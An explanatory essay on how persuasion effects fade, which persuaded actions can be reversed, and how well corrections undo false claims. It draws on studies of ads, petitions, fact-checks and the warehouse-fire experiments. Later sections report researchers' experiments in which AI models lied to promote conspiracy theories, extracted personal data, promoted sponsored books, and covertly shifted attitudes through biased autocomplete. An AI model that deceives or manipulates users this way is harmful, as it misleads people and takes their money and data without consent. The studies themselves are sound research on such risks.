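Political scientists had already seen the effects of campaign advertising fade quickly. In 2006, researchers randomized television advertising in Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. According to figures quoted by Washington Monthly, 1,000 gross rating points of advertising, enough for the average viewer to see about ten ads, raised his vote share by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later, the estimated effect was −0.17 points, which was not detectable.

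*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched records of where ads ran with voter surveys. In the 2000 presidential race, the effect of ads had a half-life of about four days, but a small part of it lasted at least six weeks. At a constant four-day half-life, less than 0.1% would have been left by then, so these data also suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and the rest fades slowly. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the immediate effects were larger, but the half-life was only one to two days and nothing detectable lasted.

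Email B is probably more like a television ad than a nine-minute conversation. If its effect on attitudes fades as quickly as an ad's, nearly all of it would be gone after a few weeks. The follow-ups in AI persuasion studies tracked people who had held conversations, so they may overstate how long the effect of a short message lasts.

Canvassing has a better record of lasting effects than advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long personal conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. In their own contests, the human persuaders, who included canvassers, had no detectable effect months later. But those canvassers were typing to strangers about policies that other people had chosen, which is very different from talking to someone on their doorstep.

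### Why part of the shift stays

Hill and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two ways of forming an opinion. Some people form an opinion only when asked, using whatever they can remember, so a message influences them only while they remember it. Others judge each message as it arrives and keep a running tally, so their opinion can outlast their memory of the message. Hill and colleagues think the first way is more common, which would explain why most of the effect disappears. They cite an experiment in which strong arguments about urban growth changed people's views, but most of the change was gone 21 days later. The change lasted only in the few people who scored highest on a test of how readily they think arguments through.

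American voters who could recall something of their conversation with an AI did not keep significantly more of the change than those who could recall nothing. This is what we would expect if people keep a running tally, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fairly large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's influence fades faster than a person's. They had reason to expect it would, because AI's long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

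Some of the early effect may never have been real. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes a common suspicion that participants first give the answer they think the researchers want, then feel less pressure to do so later. If so, some of the quick loss comes from that pressure easing, and people who really changed their minds kept more of the change than the retention figures suggest. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the American election study, cites the third of the effect that persisted as a reason not to dismiss the initial shifts as volatile and inconsequential. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their ten-month result, since inattention or politeness in the first survey would not easily produce an effect months later.

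An average remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that about one person in ten moved by 19 points and the rest returned to their original opinions. Waiting longer might be enough in the first case. In the second, a minority would still hold a very different opinion ten months later, and the campaign group couldn't easily identify them.

### Why the date matters

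The effect of a message may not have time to fade before an election. Suppose email B's effect has a half-life of four days, like that of the presidential ads. If the group withdraws the email two days before the vote, about 70% of the effect will remain on election day. If the group withdraws it six weeks before the vote, almost all of the effect will be gone by then, apart from any part that fades more slowly.

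Hill and colleagues examined county voting records from 2000 and found that even short-lived effects of advertising carried over into votes. About half of the effect that remained on election day came from ads shown in the final week, and the other half came from ads shown in the five weeks before that.

Because the effects fade, campaigns have a reason to send their most persuasive messages just before the election. Quick tests are also more useful to them then. A survey taken right after exposure in June is a poor guide to how people will vote in November, but on the last weekend it measures nearly the same effect that the message will have on votes. A false claim that does best in such a survey can therefore influence the result even if every reader has returned to their earlier opinion a month later.

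## Which actions remain after the persuasion has faded?

An action stays done unless somebody undoes it, even if the opinion that led to it returns to where it was on its own. Even if the subscriber who read email B no longer dislikes the rival six months later, the campaign group still has her $20, and her vote still counted.

### From refunds to votes

Actions differ in how much of them anyone can undo and in whose cooperation that takes. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

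| Action | What someone can undo | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase with a refund right | The buyer cancels and gets the price back | Return postage and lost time |
| Signature on a petition | The organizer removes the name on request | Any influence the signature had while it counted |
| Donation | The recipient returns the money, if it agrees to | Whatever the money has already paid for |
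| Disclosure of private information | The recipient deletes its copy | Other copies, and what people have learned |
| Vote | Nothing after the count | The vote's share in the result |
| Self-harm | Nothing, though treatment can help recovery | Lasting injury or death |

The order can change with the circumstances. A charity may return a gift the next morning, while a petition has had its effect once it reaches a minister. An action can also be irreversible without being serious, since a £1 gift that can't be returned does little damage.

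People often don't reverse a choice even when they can. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. A similar share, 26.8%, did so when a chatbot only listed them first, but 61.2% did when a chatbot was told to promote them.

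Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1. They could decide again after a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants how they were influenced or deceived. Among those a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third, so most who had chosen to keep the book did so again.

That doesn't prove they were content, because they could exchange the book only for a dollar, not for the book they would otherwise have picked. But the sponsored titles were selected at random, so a reader the chatbot had steered may have liked her book just as well. Outside an experiment, she would probably never have been debriefed. Only 22.3% of the people in the 61.2% group reported noticing any bias or promotion, and a buyer who notices nothing has no particular reason to ask for a refund.

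Disclosure is harder to reverse because reversing it depends on whoever holds the information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 people that tested chatbots the researchers had designed to draw out personal details. More than 90% of people who talked with them disclosed some, compared with 24% of people who received a voluntary form. Some participants protected themselves by giving false details. The researchers explained the purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data, which a real data thief would not do.

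### Signatures on real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model tried to get the person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The comparison group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. To be counted as signing, participants then had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and click to sign.

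The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. About four in five responses came from these conversations, so the two experiments produced roughly 2,400 extra signatures. The team debriefed participants but did not store the names and email addresses they had entered, so it could not withdraw the signatures itself. The signers had also agreed to further emails, so the organizations could keep contacting them after the conversations ended.

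Effects on other actions were mostly smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organization an extra 4.9 points of a cash bonus. In the second, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to it rather than to another charity or nobody. All of these actions took little money or effort, and the participants were paid volunteers, so the results may not carry over to larger commitments or to people who would close the chat window.

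The AI mainly got signatures from people who already supported the petition, but it changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't. A supporter who signs may not have changed her mind at all. In that case, the signature is the only effect, and there is no attitude change to fade. A survey of her opinions before and after the conversation would not detect it.

The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. In one, which raised signing by 21.2 points, the AI helped people plan when, where and how they would act. Participants could sign straight away. But if a campaign used the same strategy to get people to plan a vote or a donation for the following week, some might carry out the plan after the campaign had withdrawn the message.

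### Do changes in attitude predict actions?

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, so their results give a team little basis for estimating one effect from the other. The first experiment had 15 conditions, each combining an AI model with a type of prompt. Across them, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

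These correlations compare conditions, not people, so they do not mean that a person's attitudes have nothing to do with what she does. They are also very uncertain, because each condition supplies only one data point. A standard formula gives an approximate 95% range for a correlation r from n points:

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

The range is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both results could easily fit a modest positive relation or no relation.

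The estimates could also be too low. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. Each condition's effect is also an estimate, and random error in either measure tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

Some evidence suggests that the conversations that best change attitudes differ from those that best increase signing. Prompting the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in the second experiment it produced the smallest increase in signing. Conditions in which people felt they had learned more also had larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The signing correlations are as imprecise as the earlier ones.

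Older research found a much closer match. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results within 317 studies, which covered 22 ways of varying a message. The kinds of message that did better on attitudes generally did better on behaviour by a similar amount, and stated intentions predicted behaviour especially well. These studies predate today's chatbots. The petition experiments may be an exception to this pattern, or they may have had too few conditions to detect it.

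Either way, the campaign group can't tell from its readers' attitudes what they did. Even if a survey found that readers of email B felt the same about the rival as everyone else, some of them could still have donated because of the email.

### A gift that outlasted the willingness to give

In the last of the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the same action twice, months apart. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Others had talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. A smaller comparison group had talked with an AI about something unrelated.

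The AI raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more.

About four and a half months later, the team offered participants a new £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. The AI's estimated lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4, with a plausible range of −2.2 to 5.0. A small lead could remain, but even the top of that range is only about a third of the original. The team had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance. The new decision is also an imperfect measure of how people felt about the charity, because some earlier donors may have thought they had already given enough.

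The AI's effect was no longer detectable in the later decision, but the charity kept the first gifts. Those from the 1,528 people who talked with the AI totaled about £325 more than the charity would otherwise have received.

The result is partly reassuring for anyone worried about AI persuasion. There was no sign that a first gift started a habit of giving, so the harm from a single dishonest appeal might be limited to what people gave at the time. They would still have to recover that.

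### What the law lets people take back

Some institutions give people time to reconsider and reverse an action. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives consumers 14 days to cancel most purchases they make online, by phone or on the doorstep, without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays the return postage. If the seller never told the buyer about the right to cancel, the buyer gets up to 12 more months to use it.

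Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a prominent way to cancel, according to *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), a note to sellers from the law firm K&L Gates. The Council of the EU's text of the rule requires a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, that stays available throughout the withdrawal period.

The European Union's *Returns*, a guide for shoppers, lists many exceptions to the right to cancel, including concert tickets, food that spoils quickly, made-to-order goods and urgent repairs. Buyers can also lose the right to cancel digital content once they start downloading it, if they expressly agreed to that. An e-book like those in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues could easily fall under this exception. The directive doesn't cover gambling at all, and since it applies to contracts between consumers and traders,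 it would not normally cover a gift to a campaign.

Two weeks may also be too short. The follow-ups of political conversations suggest that more than half of the effect on attitudes would remain after 14 days. If a chatbot's influence on shoppers fades at the same rate, many of them would still want the product when the right to cancel expires. If it fades as fast as the effect of a television advertisement, two weeks is plenty. Salvi and colleagues let people reconsider only within the same session, so their results don't show which rate is more accurate.

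Privacy law offers a weaker kind of reversal. *Conditions for consent*, an article of the General Data Protection Regulation, lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data at any time. Like a rollback, withdrawal mainly affects what happens next, and it does not make earlier use unlawful. Signatures can be easier to remove. People who have signed a petition through the European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU scheme, can ask the organizers to erase their data and stop emailing them, according to the scheme's *Data Protection Guidance*.

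All these rights belong to the person who acted. If the subscriber persuaded her brother to donate too, he would have to ask for his own money back, and he may not know that the claim about hospitals came from email B. Neither the petition experiments nor the Save the Children experiment measured whether participants later persuaded anyone else, so their results cover only the actions of the people who had the conversations.

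## Does telling people that a claim was false undo its influence?

A correction may change the belief behind a vote, though it can't take back the vote itself. If the campaign group writes to the readers of email B and admits that the bill would not close rural hospitals, many will accept that, but some of them will keep using the claim. One reader may mention closures when a friend asks her why nurses oppose the bill, even though she would call the claim false if asked about it directly. Psychologists call this lingering influence of a corrected claim on reasoning the continued influence effect. They have studied it since 1988, often with the same story about a fire.

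### The warehouse fire

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), 61 students read a series of short reports about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Early on, they read that a short circuit had occurred near a closet containing carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders. Six reports later, some of them read that the closet had contained no such materials. Everyone then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that relied on paint, gas or carelessness.

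Students who never saw the correction gave an average of 3.9 such answers, and those who saw it gave 3.4. The difference could be due to chance, even though 80% of those who saw the correction remembered it.

Yet when the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. A survey that asks only whether a claim is true could therefore miss much of the claim's influence. The gap between answers to direct and indirect questions isn't always this wide. In later experiments with common myths, people's answers to indirect questions closely tracked how strongly they said they believed the myth.

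### What the comparison groups measure

A third group of students read that the closet was empty from the start and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They gave 1.1 answers about paint, gas or carelessness. With all three groups, it is possible to separate what a correction achieves from what it leaves behind:

benefit of the correction = uncorrected − corrected

remaining influence = corrected − never told

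Here the benefit was about 0.5 answers and the remaining influence about 2.3, so the correction removed roughly a sixth of the claim's effect.

Many experiments make only one of the two comparisons. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated a 1994 version of the fire experiment with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible explanations. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to explanations based on the claim, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the claim. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original. The experiment confirms that some influence remained, but it had no uncorrected group, so it can't show how much the correction helped.

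Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, included an uncorrected group in each of four online experiments. A plain correction significantly reduced reliance on the false claim in two of the four. They suspect that the benefit is too small to detect in experiments of the usual size, at least when people answer in their own words.

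Two of the experiments also included people who read the claim only in its correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had actually been empty. These people mentioned the paint and gas about as often as those who had also read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers conclude that readers may remember the paint without remembering that it wasn't there. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may instead have removed everything the original claim had added. Only a comparison with people who never read about the paint could show which explanation is right.

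Corrections look much better in the largest test with real political claims. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 widely shared falsehoods on 17,681 people during the 2020 American election campaign. Some people saw the falsehood, some saw it followed by a fact-check from PolitiFact, and some saw neither. On a 100-point scale, the falsehoods raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points, and the fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both therefore ended up about 6 points less convinced of the falsehood than people who saw neither.

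A correction can do better than "never told" in this way because the claims were already in circulation, so some people in the comparison group probably believed them before the experiment and nobody had corrected them. Email B's claim about hospitals is new, so its readers have less earlier error for a correction to remove. Coppock and colleagues also asked directly about each claim, and the fire experiment suggests that this kind of question is the easiest to get right.

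### Why a claim outlasts its correction

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. The paint and gas explained the explosions and toxic fumes, and once readers learn that the closet was empty, nothing else in the story explains them. Readers may prefer an account they know to be faulty to an incomplete one.

Johnson and Seifert tested this with another 81 students by giving some of them a replacement cause. These students learned that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

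| What students read | Answers implying careless storage | Answers implying arson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a plain correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction with evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet from the start, with evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The plain correction barely reduced the claim's influence, while the correction that gave an alternative explanation removed about three-quarters of it. But students given the arson explanation still mentioned the paint and gas without qualification about three times each, compared with 0.3 times among those who had never read about them. For email B, this suggests that "the bill will not close hospitals" is a weak correction if some local hospitals really are closing. The campaign group should also explain why they are closing.

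A 2026 experiment supports the idea that readers fail to revise their whole account of what happened. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. One source blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and another retracted the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The researchers asked people how they understood the story after the accusation and again after the retraction.

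When people knew in advance how credible each source was, a retracted accusation kept more influence if the accuser was credible and less if the retractor was. Most of this effect appeared to work through how people understood the story after the retraction. The evidence for this isn't conclusive, because the questions about understanding and the final judgments both measured reliance on the accusation, so we would expect them to be related anyway. Credibility made no difference when people learned about it only after reading the source's statement, even though they learned it before giving their final judgments. So readers who later discover that a campaign group is careless with facts may not discount what it told them.

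Another explanation is that people remember the correction but don't think of it when it matters. Recalling a correction when a researcher asks about it is easier than thinking of it unprompted while explaining an explosion, so repeated recall tests don't rule this explanation out, though they seem to count against it. In the second fire experiment, for example, 95% of students who read the plain correction could recall it, yet they relied on the claim almost as much as students who never saw a correction. Experiments lasting a month have also shown that the memory explanation is much stronger after a delay.

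Some people remember a correction but don't believe it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment about a minibus accident in which over 40% of those who remembered the correction rejected it. Those who rejected it relied on the false information about as much as people who had never received a correction.

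A third possible explanation is familiarity. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have seen it before, and a correction usually repeats the false claim. If this familiarity weakens corrections, belief in facts should last longer than disbelief in myths. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, tested this by telling 93 students which of 40 statements were true. A week later, belief in the facts had held steady, but belief in the myths had partly returned. The same happened among 109 people over 50, though between one and three weeks afterward, their beliefs about facts and myths reverted equally.

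Part of this difference may come from the scale. Participants started near 6 out of 10 for both kinds of statement, so belief in a myth could fall by about 6 points, while belief in a fact could rise by only about 4. Belief in the myths could therefore rebound further. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared myths and facts whose ratings had similar room to change, most of the difference disappeared.

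The first fire experiment also fits this explanation poorly. Most of the students who read about the shop across the street remembered its paint and gas, but they rarely used them to explain the fire. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), reminding readers of the false claim while correcting it reduced its later influence. So a campaign group that avoids repeating its own false claim would probably write a worse correction.

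### Feelings that survive the correction

The subscriber who now accepts that hospitals are safe may still like the rival less than she did before email B. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) is named for this kind of leftover attitude, which appeared in three experiments on negative political information even when the correction came immediately and people accepted it.

An echo can arise in two ways. In one, people keep a running tally of their feelings about a politician. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* explains that an accusation tends to provoke a stronger feeling than a dry factual correction, so the correction doesn't fully restore the tally. In the other, people reason consciously and might decide, for example, that a politician who attracts such accusations has probably done something wrong.

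In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans mock social media posts about invented candidates. Candidates who were accused of misconduct and then cleared by a second post still got lower ratings than candidates who were never accused. The difference was about half a standard deviation immediately after the posts, and about a quarter of a standard deviation both half an hour and two days later. It persisted even when participants correctly recognized both the accusation and the refutation, so forgetting can't fully explain it.

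Two of the three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found no echo. The researchers told people that a man named John had done something bad, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife, and then retracted the accusation. People fully discounted it in those two experiments, but in the other it continued to lower their opinion of him. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that an accusation may have a more lasting effect when it fits what people already think of someone. They note that the echo hurt Thorson's candidates only among supporters of the opposing party.

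That is bad for the rival in email B, because most of the campaign group's subscribers presumably opposed him already. But if he is well known, the claim may not have changed their feelings about him much. Coppock and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards the politicians and groups in the 21 falsehoods they studied. Neither the falsehoods nor the fact-checks moved those ratings by as much as a quarter of a point out of 100. An invented candidate is much easier to damage, since one accusation may be most of what people know about him.

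### People forget corrections too

Most of a persuasive message's effect fades with time. The effect of a correction also fades, so a false claim can regain some of its influence after people have been told it was false.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues corrected 16 false statements for 410 people and asked about them again a month later. Immediately after the corrections, people believed 11.7% of the statements. A month later they believed 27.4%. The researchers measured how much of a correction's benefit people had lost with this index:

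b = (later belief − belief just after correction) / (original belief − belief just after correction)

A b of 0 means the correction held completely, and a b of 1 means belief returned to where it started. For the eight myths in the matched comparison with facts, b averaged 0.49, so about half of the correction's benefit had been lost.

People seem to have forgotten the correction rather than come to doubt it. The share of cases in which they believed a statement and misremembered the researchers calling it true rose from 4.1% to 15.6%. The share in which they remembered the correction but believed the statement anyway stayed at 6% to 7%. People may forget corrections faster in real life, because this study made participants pay attention by having them rate how surprising they found each one.

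Other studies vary in how long the effects of corrections lasted. Coppock and colleagues still detected 66% of the initial effect of their fact-checks after a week and 50% after more than two weeks. They cite earlier work in which about 40% remained after two weeks, and one study of COVID-19 corrections in the United States and Britain in which none of the effect lasted. In experiments by Swire and colleagues, explaining why a myth was wrong reduced belief in it for longer than just saying it was false, although people aged 65 and over benefited less from the added detail after a week or more.

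What happens to the audience overall depends on whether the claim or the correction fades faster. Suppose that email B raises belief in the closures by 10 points and that a correction the next day removes 9 of them. If people keep 90% of the claim's effect from each week to the next but only 80% of the correction's, then

remaining shift after n weeks = 10 × 0.9ⁿ − 9 × 0.8ⁿ

The shift starts at 1 point, grows to about 3 points by the fifth or sixth week, and then shrinks. A team that surveyed its readers just after the correction would think it had almost completely solved the problem. If the correction's effect outlasted the claim's, the shift would instead soon fall below zero.

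These retention rates are invented. Real ones are hard to get because researchers have to leave people believing a falsehood to measure how long its effect lasts without a correction. Coppock and colleagues thought that unethical, so at the end of the first survey they showed the fact-checks to the people who had seen the falsehoods. Repeating the correction would help in either case, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend it.

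### Corrections rarely backfire

Some early work suggested that correcting a claim could make people believe it more, a result known as the backfire effect. The version based on familiarity was heavily influenced by an unpublished 2007 manuscript about a flyer that listed myths and facts about flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine than people who had seen no flyer. Swire and colleagues note that the topic was contentious, so readers may have been defending their existing views.

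The backfire effect has replicated poorly. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports weak signs of it in one experiment, but these disappeared in an exact repeat with more participants. A third experiment used new claims, a week's delay and a distracting task to make a backfire from familiarity as likely as possible, and still found evidence against one. None of the fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues tested increased false belief, and they cite a study of corrections on 63 issues that also found no backfire. The campaign group therefore has little reason to withhold a correction for fear of strengthening the false belief.

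### A dispute about averages

Researchers have used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, to try to settle how well corrections work. The three best-known seem to contradict each other, partly because they averaged different things.

In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and three colleagues combined 52 experimental comparisons and found that corrections had a large benefit, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. But the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reports that the false claims also kept a large influence, which was larger where corrections were more detailed. That seems to conflict with the evidence that detail helps. But this is a comparison across experiments, and researchers may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to correct.

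*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining influence after correction. The correlation was −0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

A 2023 meta-analysis of science claims by Chan and Dolores Albarracín was more pessimistic. They wrote that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero.

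That average is misleading because it combines two different comparisons. Some experiments compared corrected people with uncorrected ones, which measures the correction's benefit. Others compared corrected people with those who never saw the claim, which measures the claim's remaining influence. Chan and Albarracín counted benefits as positive and remaining influence as negative, then averaged them. Suppose people rate a false claim 60 out of 100 without a correction, 40 with one, and 20 if they never saw it. The benefit is +20 and the remaining influence is −20, so the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's effect.

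In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-criticism blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. Using the published data, he averaged the two kinds of result separately and got a benefit of 0.48 standard deviations and a remaining influence of 0.39. He advises against citing even these figures as typical, because the studies within each group also differ too much for their average to be meaningful.

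Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that published the meta-analysis. By their count, 35% of the papers they checked cited the meta-analysis as evidence that correcting science claims has little or no effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never said corrections had no effect, and that only 6 of those 52 papers had interpreted them that way. They meant to measure whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and a score of zero meant that a correction had removed half of it. Only 28% of the experiments included both comparisons, so combining them let the team use more data.

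They also had evidence that researchers were publishing selectively. Results showing weak benefits seemed to be missing from studies of corrections, and results showing little remaining influence seemed to be missing from studies of persistence. This is a good reason to suspect that both separate averages are too high. The combined results looked more balanced, but opposite biases can cancel out without making the combined average easier to interpret. That average also depends on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run.

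The two sides disagree more about how to summarize the evidence than about the facts. The reply itself reports that corrections of science claims have a benefit of 0.39 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.28 to 0.50. Corrections usually help but often leave some influence behind, and the amount can't be summarized in a single number.

The campaign group can learn more from the differences between experiments than from the averages. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview, and come from whoever made the false claim. They work less well when the original source was credible, when people had seen the claim several times, and when the correction came late. The campaign group is therefore the right sender for a correction of email B. But its subscribers probably trust it, which makes the original claim harder to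 correct, and a correction that clears a politician they dislike won't fit their worldview. Of these conditions, the group can still control how soon it writes and whether it gives readers another explanation for the closures.

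## When does correction undo influence by an AI system?

In most experiments on corrections, everyone read the same text, such as the reports about the fire. An AI system can instead answer one person's doubts or suggest words as she writes, and either kind of influence might be harder to correct. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results. In one, a corrective conversation left people believing a conspiracy theory less than they had before an AI model argued for it. In the other, telling people that an AI tool was biased did not reduce its influence on them.

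### A conversation that reversed another conversation

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model that was allowed to lie then argued for or against the theory. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o (814 participants), arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. A version without safeguards had similar effects.

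The researchers then corrected everyone who had heard the case for their theory. They first read a notice that the AI might have misled them, and answered questions to show that they had understood it. They then had a second conversation, with an AI that had the transcript of the first and rebutted the false claims in it one by one. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% confident at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99% confident after the first conversation, and 10% confident after the second.

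Comparing people's belief with its starting level is a lenient test, though. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.9 points below where they started. Those who heard the false case and then the correction ended up about 10 points more convinced than that group, so some of the false case's effect may have persisted. The comparison is rough, because the corrective conversation addressed the first AI's false claims rather than the theory as a whole.

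Participants gave their last rating right after the second conversation, so the result doesn't show whether the reversal lasted. They also knew by then which answer the researchers considered correct, which may have lowered some ratings. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the effect of correction didn't fade over two months, but no AI had argued for the beliefs being corrected.

Participants also rated the misleading model more favorably than other participants rated the model that argued against their theory. They found its arguments stronger, its information newer and its manner less adversarial. The two groups rated their models as about equally unbiased. A company that chose between these versions by user ratings would probably pick the one that promoted conspiracy theories.

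### Misleading people with accurate facts

In a further experiment with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. Arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. The share of clearly false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Sometimes the model started out supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

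The remaining 4.55 points are a problem for anyone writing corrections because a model can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context (researchers call this paltering), which leaves a fact-checker few false sentences to retract. Belief still fell considerably after the corrective conversation in this experiment, so apparently such a conversation can also supply missing context. But nearly all the theories were themselves false, so the correcting AI had a false conclusion to argue against, which it would not have if the original content were an accurate but one-sided case for a tax policy.

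### Suggestions that appear while people write

The other study is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Its 2,582 participants wrote about public issues, some with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the tool to favour one side. The attitudes of participants who used it moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence.

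In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. As they typed, some saw suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. Their attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with those of people who wrote unaided. That is almost an eighth of the scale's range, about as large as the 11.9-point shift in the conspiracy experiment. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with the tool who accepted none of its suggestions.

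The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The team had measured everyone's attitudes weeks earlier. It told some people before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the AI was biased and that they should be careful. Neither notice reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that such notices "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, so a small benefit is possible.

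### Labels and warnings

Labels that only identify AI as the source seem to have almost no effect on how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label crediting an AI or a human believed it, but the labels did not change how much the messages moved their views.

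*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same in live conversations with 1,500 UK adults. People learned little from the label, because at least 98% of every group, including the group without a label, said they had talked with an AI chatbot. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Reading the instructions halved the persuasive effect and made people more willing to penalize the campaign behind the chatbot.

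A less detailed warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation with a language model, some people read that such models may present information selectively and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by about 46% (plausible range 33% to 58%). Telling people which side the model would take as well made no detectable difference.

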